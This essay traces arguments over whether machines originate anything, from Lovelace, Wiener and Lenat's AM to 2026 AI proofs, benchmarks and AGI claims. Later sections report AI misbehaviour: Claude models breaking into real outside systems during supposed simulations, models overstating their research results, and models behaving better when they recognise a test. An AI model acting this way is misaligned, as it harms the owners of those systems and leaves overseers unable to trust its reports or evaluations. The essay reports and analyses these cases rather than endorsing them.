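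In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. In the last of her own *Notes by the Translator*, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned readers against exaggerating the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

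Lovelace still had a high opinion of the machine. She thought it might compose elaborate music if a person first worked out the rules of harmony and stated them in a form it could use.

Turing answered Lovelace in 1950. He agreed that she had no evidence of a machine originating anything, but argued that this did not show that no machine could. He also rejected the related claim that a machine can never surprise anyone. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought people who denied this were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. But someone can know the rules of multiplication without knowing the product of two twenty-digit numbers.

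Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since bugs also surprise programmers. Turing's argument from learning is better. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it would be strange to say that the machine did only what the teacher knew how to order it to do.

Turing also compared minds with an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. If each idea leads on average to r further ideas, and r is less than 1, one idea produces 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) ideas in total, counting itself. At r = 0.8 the total is five. If r is greater than 1, the ideas keep multiplying. Turing thought most human minds were below the critical size, and asked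 whether one could build a machine above it. Lovelace's remark can then be tested by giving a machine some ideas and seeing whether it stops producing new ones.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. By 1960 he thought the popular version of Lovelace's remark, that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, was false and dangerous. People took it to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine did. Many people already worried about automation. According to Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

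Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took his main evidence from checkers programs that learn. Such a program gives numerical weights to features of a position, such as how freely the pieces can move. From time to time it stops playing and uses the record of past games to work out which weights would have best fitted the games won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that these machines showed originality and "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

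The conclusion about control does not follow, because someone who loses to a checkers program can still switch it off. Wiener had a better argument, based on speed. He conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but a fast machine could do its damage before then. To stop it in time, they need to know that something is wrong and how to intervene. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch nuclear weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could win on points and destroy the country.

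Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had learned to beat him, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless it malfunctions. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, which prints part of the reply, omits the words "Wiener to the contrary" from that sentence, and Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes them. Samuel held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified. He allowed that a program might rewrite its own rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but only after people had told it how to proceed.

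Samuel's checkers program illustrates two meanings of "put in." In a 1959 paper he explained that he had given it the rules, a list of features that might matter, and a large fixed weight on being ahead in pieces, so that it had something to aim at. The program found the right weights for the other features itself. It compared its quick score for a position with the score it got from looking several moves ahead, then adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. Sometimes it got worse with practice, and Samuel had to help by setting its largest weight back to zero.

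The final weights in Samuel's program followed from what he had put in, just as a product follows from the two numbers multiplied. If "put in" means only this, he was right, but the claim sets no limit on what a machine can achieve. If it means that the makers already had the answer, his own program was a counterexample, because he did not know the weights and could not play as well as the program that used them. Wiener was denying this second claim, while Samuel was mostly defending the first.

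They also talked past each other about the will. Wiener's examples do not need a machine with a will of its own, since the bottle factory does what its owner asked. He compared machines with genies, but he had in mind the magic of folk tales, which grants a wish as worded and ruins the person who made it. Samuel never dealt with this in the passages that people usually quote. Commenting on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) praised him for saying that the dangers of machines were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", but called his later fears "almost paranoid". Asking a factory for as many bottles as possible is also human stupidity, though, so Wiener had changed his mind less than Samuel supposed.

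They did disagree about whether a machine could ever have a will. Samuel thought that anyone who believed so must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion. This leaves out the possibility that people have wills produced by physical processes in the brain. Douglas Hofstadter replied in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that if a machine has no will because it did not choose its own basic rules, then people have none either, because they did not design their own brains.

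In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests they had been told were simulations. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

People had set those tasks, so the incidents fit Samuel's view to the extent that they do not show a machine developing a will of its own. But nobody had specified the rules by which the models got from the task to the break-in. Those rules came from training, so Samuel's account of where a machine's smaller aims come from no longer holds. Anthropic had to investigate afterwards to find out what had gone wrong, which fits Wiener's warning that understanding may arrive too late.

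### What AM was given and what it found

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program called AM that seemed to originate a great deal. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that AM began with about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics. In one hour it rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers, and theorems such as the uniqueness of every whole number's prime factorization above 1. Lenat told the software designer Stephen Wolfram about the program at the beginning of the 1980s, and Wolfram was dismissive. He recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that he asked, "What did you put in? What did you get out?"

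AM stored each concept as a record with slots such as definition, examples and generalisations. It kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and ranked them by how worthwhile they seemed. It took the top task, collected the heuristics that applied, and ran them. A heuristic could fill in a slot, suggest another task or create a new concept.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, who had partly rebuilt the program, describes how AM got from sets to numbers. With the details of the definitions filled in, the steps were roughly these:

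1. Lenat gave AM a test for whether two lists are equal. They are equal if their first items match and what remains of each list is also equal.
2. AM loosened the test by dropping the condition about the first items. Two lists now pass whenever they are the same size, whatever they contain.
3. A heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same size equal. It replaced every item with the symbol T, so a list of three cats and a list of three dogs both became T, T, T.
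4. Lenat saw that the resulting concept, "Bags-of-Ts", could stand for the numbers, and named it "Numbers".
5. AM applied its operations on lists to the new concept and got addition, multiplication and, later, the primes.

AM never connected its bags with counting, and they looked like numbers only because of the name Lenat gave them. They also had properties that numbers themselves do not have. For example, the bag for two is part of the bag for three.

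AM used CANONIZE only once, for this step, exactly where the demonstration needed it. This makes one suspect that Lenat wrote the rule with the answer in mind. Haase's more charitable explanation is that CANONIZE could recognise only a few kinds of sameness, which Lenat had fixed in advance, and that the concepts it produced had too little structure for it to work on again. Haase thinks rules like this were an important reason why AM, which was below the critical size in Turing's terms, stopped finding anything interesting.

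### The audit and Lenat's answers

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) examined whether Lenat's published account of AM explained the program's behaviour. They called its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance", and argued that other researchers cannot build on a program whose theory nobody has clearly stated. For instance, some of the printed rules applied only "after trying to" do something else, but the simple procedure in Lenat's thesis gave no way of checking whether that had been tried.

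Lenat conceded many of the details. The thesis listed more than 240 rules, but the running program had about 150, some of them very large, because he had often combined several into one. He insisted that the basic procedure worked as he had described it. Although he wished the critics had criticized someone else's program, he strongly agreed with their general complaint about how AI researchers reported their work.

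If much of a rule's content is in unpublished code, a reader cannot tell how much mathematics the program contained before it started, which matters for deciding whether the program or its makers did the work.

By 1984, when they published *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown thought AM had succeeded largely because of Lisp, the programming language in which Lenat had written its concepts. Many mathematical concepts have very short definitions in Lisp, and a small change to a short definition often produces another meaningful concept, as it did with the equal lists, whereas a random change to a long program usually produces nonsense. They asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts that such programs discover.

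This moves much of the credit from the program to its representation, which a person had chosen. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, also invented new heuristics. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes having to re-engineer the close fit between language and subject that AM had by luck.

Lenat's program EURISKO helped him design a fleet that won a war-game tournament in 1981. He let the program run overnight, and each morning he removed the heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, he credited about 60 per cent of the win to himself and 40 per cent to the program, and thought that neither could have won alone.

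Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counted three explanations of AM that Lenat and his co-authors had given over about ten years: first the heuristics, then the representation, and then the program's lack of common-sense knowledge, which they offered as the reason it stalled. Dietterich suspected that none of them was right, and that AM's operations for creating concepts produced a great many interesting ones on their own. A student named Weimin Shen had written a set of such operations and applied them by brute force, without heuristics. This produced addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more. Lenat, however, had found that AM made no useful progress when it picked its tasks at random. Both results could be right, since a systematic search differs from a random one. Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because no one had done the experiments that would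 have settled the matter.

The argument over AM suggests four questions about any result that people credit to a machine.

- Who chose the problem? Lenat never told AM to look for primes, but he chose to start it close to arithmetic.
- Who chose the representation? Lenat chose Lisp, in which small changes to a definition tend to make sense.
- Who decided when to stop? Lenat could redirect a run, and he decided when it had produced enough.
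- Who chose which results to show? Lenat showed people the primes, but he admitted that most of AM's other concepts were either well known already or worthless. One of them was an operation that tests whether two things are equal and then puts the answer, true or false, into a set.

### Proofs and discoveries in 2026

An AI system has now solved the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. An operator here is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. For example, if an operator puts a zero in front of every infinite sequence of numbers, sequences that already begin with zero still do so afterwards, so they form an invariant subspace. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the natural extension of ordinary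 space to infinitely many dimensions, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Bounded means there is a limit to how much the operator can stretch anything, and closed means the subspace contains its limit points.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), an internal model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. A formal version also passed computer proof checkers.

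People posed the problem and defined its terms. Per Enflo and Charles Read had also built operators of this kind on other infinite-dimensional spaces decades earlier, so a model had much to learn from. But any mathematician who solves a famous problem also starts with a problem others posed and the work they did on it. Nobody had to judge when the proof was good enough, because a proof is finished when every step is valid, and a computer can check that.

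Anthropic might have tried a hundred problems and published only this success. That would greatly affect any estimate of how often the model succeeds, but the model would still have found the counterexample. No one could have put it into the model, because no one knew it. The objection that a machine returns only what people gave it has failed for proofs like this, which are of the kind Simon forecast for 1967.

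Other results that year had more mixed origins. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions about how long certain computations must take. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the original proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened.

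Elliptic curves are equations whose "rank" measures how rich their rational solutions are. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 in a few months. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The new curves were real discoveries, but a critic could fairly say that the main idea came from a person.

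A dispute in biology is harder to settle. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the dispute in October, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

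Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). If so, the Copenhagen work did not reach the agents by those routes, but people could still have guided the search. Two groups searching the same public databases could also have found the same thing independently, as often happens in science.

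People can guide a search at the start, by telling the agents what sort of gene to look for, or at the end, by choosing what to follow up. Suppose each of the 950 agents wrote one report and a biologist picked out the only important one. The biologist would have made the equivalent of about ten yes-or-no choices, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and those choices might have required more expertise than the search did. If the agents ranked the reports themselves and put the right one first, the biologist would have added very little. The instructions and the full set of reports would show which case is closer to what happened. Proof checkers automate this kind of selection in mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for deciding which unfamiliar enzyme is interesting. As of early October, nobody knew what this enzyme did. Until people outside the company can see how the search went, the objection still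 applies to the claim that the agents made the discovery on their own.

### How much research agents do alone

The figures companies publish about AI's share of their work can conceal how much people contribute, depending on which figures they choose. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, yet a person had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

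OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour research tasks is more useful because it counts only the tasks that agents finished without help, so nobody can dismiss those tasks by saying that a researcher quietly did the hard part. The figure rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

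The researchers still chose which tasks to hand over. If they mostly gave the agents work that seemed suitable, the agents would do worse on a random sample of research tasks. But researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder work, and the success rate would then understate the improvement. Either way, a person had already decided that the task was worth doing and had cut it down to a few hours' work. The objection therefore does not undermine OpenAI's claim about these tasks, but it would apply to the conclusion that agents now do 46 per cent of research by themselves.

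In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with an important idea of their own by asking them to invent a method of training AI as good as one that people had recently developed. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, two models that had never seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, achieved 15 per cent and 2 per cent of its gain. The models overstated these results in their write-ups, so anyone who had relied on those would have been misled, much as readers of Lenat's thesis were.

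AM never had an experiment like this. Because the models did not know the answer, whatever they achieved was their own work, and Epoch could measure it against what people had done. Two newer models did better, though they did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores show how well they could use the idea but are little evidence of whether they could have thought of it. Each new model learns from more recent publications, so testers will keep needing discoveries that have not yet been published.

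In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already investigated in unpublished work, and had the original authors judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are far too few to establish a success rate, and an author may be a harsh judge of someone else's answer to the same question. Still, the agents were responsible for the whole investigation, including deciding when they had an answer, which Lenat had never left to AM.

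## What a demonstration or a test score measures

A machine can do a task by itself and still lack the ability people think the task requires, because there may be an easier way to do it. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Early critics of AI did not use the term, but several raised the same objection.

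### Fifty-two theorems in five minutes

The Logic Theorist's 38 proofs impressed people partly because proving theorems seems to take thought. Its makers argued that it needed heuristics because the mechanical method they had considered was far too slow. In the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for an IBM 704 that used no heuristics and proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, most of which was spent reading input and printing results. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) explains how the program did this.

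One of the theorems states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to prove it, and Wang's program took about three seconds. Wang's program writes each line with formulas on the left and right of an arrow, and the line holds if at least one formula on the left is false or at least one on the right is true.

1. The program starts with "not (P or Q)" on the left and "not P" on the right.
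2. It can remove a "not" by moving the rest of the formula to the other side. Doing this to "not (P or Q)" leaves the left side empty, with "not P" and "P or Q" on the right.
3. Doing the same to "not P" puts P on the left and leaves "P or Q" on the right.
4. It splits "P or Q" into two separate entries, P and Q.
5. P is now on both sides. Whether P is true or false, the line holds, so the theorem is proved.

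Every step removes a "not", an "or" or a similar word, so the program must eventually stop. If it runs out of such words and no letter is on both sides, it has found a case in which the formula is false. It never has to guess what to try next, so it doesn't need heuristics. The logician Martin Davis (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, points out that Wang gave the program only the statements of the theorems, so it was not just checking Whitehead and Russell's proofs.

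Wang expected people to call the comparison unfair because the two approaches were so different, but he thought it still revealed a basic weakness in the Logic Theorist. He wrote that one doesn't need a butcher's knife to kill a chicken, and that Newell, Shaw and Simon had failed to kill the chicken even with one. He also thought it unfair to argue for heuristics by comparing them with a particularly slow mechanical method. He would have preferred the plainer word "strategy" to "heuristic", which suggested an art of discovery but often meant only a method that might not work.

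Wang's program undermined the claim that proving these theorems required heuristics. It could not undermine Newell and Simon's other claim, that their programs solved problems the way people do, because nobody had suggested that people use Wang's method. The 38 proofs had not supported that claim either, since supporting it requires comparing a program's steps with a person's. Newell and Simon made this comparison with GPS in 1961 and found that the steps matched to some extent. They concluded, in a passage Dreyfus quotes, that GPS was "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking.

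The 52 theorems were too easy to show whether heuristics were needed, and harder mathematics may still require them. No mechanical method can settle every formula in the next branch of logic, which deals with "all" and "some", although another of Wang's programs proved about 85 per cent of the roughly 150 theorems on it in *Principia*. The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* quotes Wang as telling an audience that his results were "slight so far, but better than I expected".

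### The proof that Pappus already had

Dreyfus complained that people had called an old proof of an easy geometry theorem a discovery. The theorem is that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Schoolchildren usually prove it by drawing a line down the middle of the triangle, but the proof that Ashby admired needs no extra line. It compares a triangle ABC, in which the sides AB and AC are equal, with its mirror image, ACB. AB matches AC, AC matches AB, and the angle at A matches itself. The triangle and its mirror image are therefore identical, so the angles at B and C are equal.

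Papert replied that Dreyfus had the history wrong. Ashby had credited the proof to Gelernter's program, but Gelernter's papers did not mention it. At the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, Minsky had proposed some rules for proving theorems. People there tried the rules by hand, before anyone had written a program, and everyone was surprised when they led to this proof. As people retold the story, they credited the proof first to a program and then to a computer that had invented something. Gelernter later wrote a program based on the rules, and it proved harder theorems, including one about the diagonals of a trapezium. Papert added that Dreyfus had left out Ashby's remark that the proof was simple enough to write in about three lines.

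Papert's history shows that Dreyfus was careless, but it makes Ashby's claim look worse. Ashby had written that the proof settled "forever the question whether a machine can really produce something new", but the proof was not new and no machine had produced it. McDermott's later complaint about programs that got credit before anyone had finished them applies here.

The proof's age matters less than Dreyfus thought. The proof surprised Minsky, so he evidently had not built it into his rules, and the result was some evidence that the rules could find proofs. Rediscovering a proof can show as much ability as discovering it, if the person or program has not seen it before. This was easy to check for a page of rules in 1956, but it is much harder to check for a language model whose training data may include Pappus's proof.

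### How ALPAC measured translation

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated selected Russian sentences into readable English, such as "TNT is produced from coal." Ten years later, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences examined newer programs' translations of an ordinary article on space biology, one of which translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets".

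The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) advised the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had paid for much of the research on machine translation. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, called early translations of simple or selected text "deceptively encouraging". The 1954 translations were real, but they gave little idea of how a program would handle sentences its makers had not chosen.

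The committee asked one of its members, the Harvard psychologist John Carroll, for a better way to measure translation quality. His report, ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), compares three human and three machine translations of a Russian book, *Machine and Thought*. Carroll took 144 sentences at random from four passages and divided the translations among six sets, so that no rater saw the same sentence translated twice. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen people who read scientific Russian well rated the sentences. The raters knew that some of the translations came from machines, but not which ones.

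The raters first scored how intelligible each sentence was, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear). Carroll measured accuracy indirectly, by having the raters read the translation, then the Russian original, and score how much the original added. The undergraduates read a careful English version instead of the Russian. The score would be low if the translation had left nothing out, and 9 if it said the opposite of the original.

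The undergraduates gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, so selected examples could have made the machines look much better than they were. The raters also timed themselves, and they took longer to read the sentences they found less clear, which is some evidence that the scale measured a real difficulty.

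In a fuller paper with the same title, Carroll (1966) explained why the method had to rely on human judgment. If a computer could measure translation quality by counting, developers could use the same count to produce translations, which would make the test circular. Developers of language models now face a similar problem when they train a model on tasks like those in the test.

Intelligibility and accuracy were almost perfectly correlated in Carroll's results, but they need not be in other translations. *The State of the Art of Automatic Language Translation* (Oettinger, 1963) described a program whose output looked neater than its rivals' because it usually printed only one English equivalent for each Russian word. In tests by a potential user, readers were helpless whenever that word was wrong, which confirmed Bar-Hillel's worry about smooth translations. Today's language models write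 clearly whether or not they are right, so a test of intelligibility would now be a poor measure of accuracy.

ALPAC defined machine translation as useful output produced without human editing. It concluded that there had been no such translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". It also cited a study in which readers of unedited machine translations in physics were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations and understood 29 per cent less.

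Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and convinced the public that the subject was hopeless. He adds that people sometimes exaggerate its effect. Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and projects in Detroit and Texas continued into the 1970s. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, also recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the wider study of language by computer.

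Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor, but he criticises the comparison with 1954 because it set general-purpose systems, some still experimental, against a program built to handle a small set of sentences. This is a good objection if the comparison was meant to show that the field had gone backwards. But the comparison was fair as a warning about the 1954 demonstration, which had led people to expect general translation.

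Hutchins also complains that the committee considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian. This complaint is more serious, because no one could tell from Carroll's scores whether the research was worth paying for. The committee had found that the United States had more translators than it needed. The government of a country with several official languages and too few translators could have accepted all of Carroll's figures and still concluded that the research was worth paying for.

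### Taube's charge and the replies

Mortimer Taube, the librarian who had argued that human-level machine intelligence was impossible, also made a broader complaint about evidence in his 1961 book. If scientists accept an explanation merely because it could be true and nothing rules it out, he wrote, "science becomes indistinguishable from superstition". In *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI*, Bardi (2024) reads the book as an attack on a field that treated its hopes as achievements. Taube pointed out that alchemy and phrenology had once been respectable too, and he wanted critics to judge science as freely as they judge literature. One of his main targets was the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that had solved only a few kinds of well-defined puzzle despite its name. In *New Article on History of AI Criticism*, Garvey (2021) argues that much of this criticism remains relevant despite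 changes in technology.

Oettinger, who worked on machine translation himself, cited Taube when he condemned the "blatant press agentry" that had followed the field from the start. But he also thought the field had made "considerable but unspectacular progress", particularly in understanding grammar.

When Dreyfus later accused AI researchers of hiding their difficulties, Papert answered that the field's leaders had been open about them. Newell, Shaw and Simon had called the chess programs mediocre in 1963. Papert also objected that nobody could answer accusations against unnamed researchers.

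Taube's charge does not fit the Logic Theorist very well. Its makers published the list of theorems, the failures and some of the times, and Wang needed this information to beat their results. Simon's predictions also had a deadline, 1967, so they could fail, and they did. The charge is a much better fit for Simon's claim, in the same speech, that thinking machines already existed. Simon gave no test for this claim, so critics could only argue about the words.

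### What benchmarks measure

AI companies now publish far more measurements than Newell and Simon did, mostly scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. Many were presented as measuring something like "reasoning" without a settled definition of it, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

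The uncertainty in a test score can be large. If a model answers 85 per cent of 200 questions correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so another model that scores 87 per cent may be no better.

About a quarter of the benchmarks used whatever questions were convenient, such as ones borrowed from human exams. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not show how well it would handle harder ones. This hardly matters for a human candidate, because the examiner can assume that anyone who solves the problem could also do the harder arithmetic with a calculator.

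Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of problems it has not seen before, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. It gets that quarter right and 60 per cent of the rest, so it scores 25 + 45 = 70 per cent. Someone who looks only at the score cannot tell this model from one that can solve 70 per cent without having memorised any answers.

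One remedy for leaked test questions is to write new ones of the same difficulty. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for a popular test of primary-school arithmetic. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old test. The leading models scored about the same on both. Leakage is therefore a good reason to check a score, but it does not generally explain why the best models do well.

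A benchmark can also make models look worse than they are. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a program marks each solution by running tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped prepare the benchmark, said it would stop reporting scores on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found faults in more than half, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models from several companies could recall details of some of the original solutions. Because the faults lowered scores and knowledge of the solutions raised them, nobody could say how far a given score was from a model's true ability.

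Even a fair test may cover only part of a job. In March 2026 METR reported that people who maintain some of the software in SWE-bench would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for how often the same people rejected solutions written by human programmers. The result shows that passing the tests was a much lower standard than writing code a project would accept. It does not show that AI was useless for this work, since the models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a new employee would.

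### Models that recognise a test

A model's behaviour can change when its input looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have given the test the higher rating about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and people who tried the same task reached about 92 per cent.

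Recognising that it is being tested helps a model little on a mathematics test, since it still has to solve the problems. It matters much more when researchers want to know whether a model would lie or break rules in ordinary use. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model behaved somewhat worse in some of the tests, so its good behaviour had partly been a response to being tested.

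More realistic tests reduce the problem, but models can also treat reality as a test, as did the Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026. A model that has learned that strange situations are usually tests may be least reliable when one is real.

### Whether human-level AI has arrived

The dispute over whether AI has reached human level is partly about what the tests measure and partly about what "human-level" means. The usual name for the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), but people define it differently. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, with its new model Astra, AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* points out that researchers reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, while by others their systems still lack essential abilities.

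*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tries to settle the matter with a score. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, reading and writing, working memory, vision and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

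The ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. The Carroll in the name is John Carroll, who had measured translations for ALPAC. He later reanalysed more than 460 datasets from human tests to find which abilities correlate.

This gives the definition a better basis than most, but the data came from people. A machine's abilities may correlate differently, as they did in the models that could define a rhyme scheme but not use it. Researchers would have to check this before treating a short test as a measure of a whole ability.

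Adding up the scores also hides serious gaps. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory would score 90 per cent but could not learn a job over several months. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking at the separate scores as well. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires every ability might use the lowest score instead of the total, which would give GPT-5 a zero.

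Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that human-level AI already exists. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, holds that general intelligence does not require perfection, knowledge of every subject or a mind like a human one, since no individual person is good at everything. People judge one another's intelligence by what they can do across many subjects, and Chen and colleagues argue that language models meet that standard because they can converse, pass demanding exams, write programs and help with research.

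Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further and tells Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general although not very capable. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is far better than any person at one narrow task. He thinks that predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters language can attempt almost any task.

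Agüera y Arcas is right to separate how many things a system can do from how well it does them. But his definition makes AGI a much smaller achievement than the one people have been forecasting since the 1950s, because a system that can attempt almost anything could meet it while doing most things badly.

Two researchers who helped popularise the idea of AGI told Musser that current systems fall short of it. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from much less reading, instead of needing most of the internet. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

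Bach's standard concerns how a system acquired its abilities, and a machine could do every intellectual job well without meeting it. The standard still matters for jobs that involve learning something new from a few examples. Goertzel's first remark is odd as a criticism, because a machine that could do everything a capable researcher can, only faster, would be at least at human level. The remark about creativity has become harder to defend in mathematics, where AI has since solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

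Chen and colleagues argue convincingly that a machine can have human-level intelligence and still have weaknesses. But if human-level intelligence means doing the whole range of intellectual work about as well as people do, the evidence does not show that machines have reached it. The best models excel in many subjects and are far better than most people at some of this work, but METR's recent tests of judgment and OpenAI's figures for research tasks both show large gaps.

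### Raising the bar

Believers in AGI often complain that critics keep changing the standard. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter repeated a joke from the computer scientist Larry Tesler that AI is whatever machines have not done yet. Hofstadter also predicted in the book that only a program with general intelligence would beat everyone at chess, a prediction that Deep Blue later proved wrong.

Once narrow programs could win at chess, it was reasonable to stop treating the game as a test of general intelligence. A result is good evidence for an ability only if machines without the ability would probably fail to achieve it. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance that a program is generally intelligent, and thinks that an intelligent program would win 90 per cent of the time and a narrow one 10 per cent. A win multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1, so the chance rises to 50 per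 cent. If narrow programs turn out to win 90 per cent of the time too, a win leaves the chance at 10 per cent.

The critic needs a reason for changing that estimate besides disliking the result. Deep Blue's critics had an obvious one, since it could only play chess. Dropping a test is harder to justify when the machine that passed it also does well on the related tasks the test was supposed to predict. A critic who has dropped ten tests should also ask whether the machines that passed them are now much more capable, even if no single test was decisive.

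People who claim that machines have reached human-level intelligence also change the standard for it. Musser observes that AI researchers used to redefine intelligence after each success to preserve a distinction between people and machines, whereas the leading companies now try to remove it. A company that chooses a definition of AGI after seeing its model's scores is in the same position as a critic who chooses a new test after a machine passes the old one.

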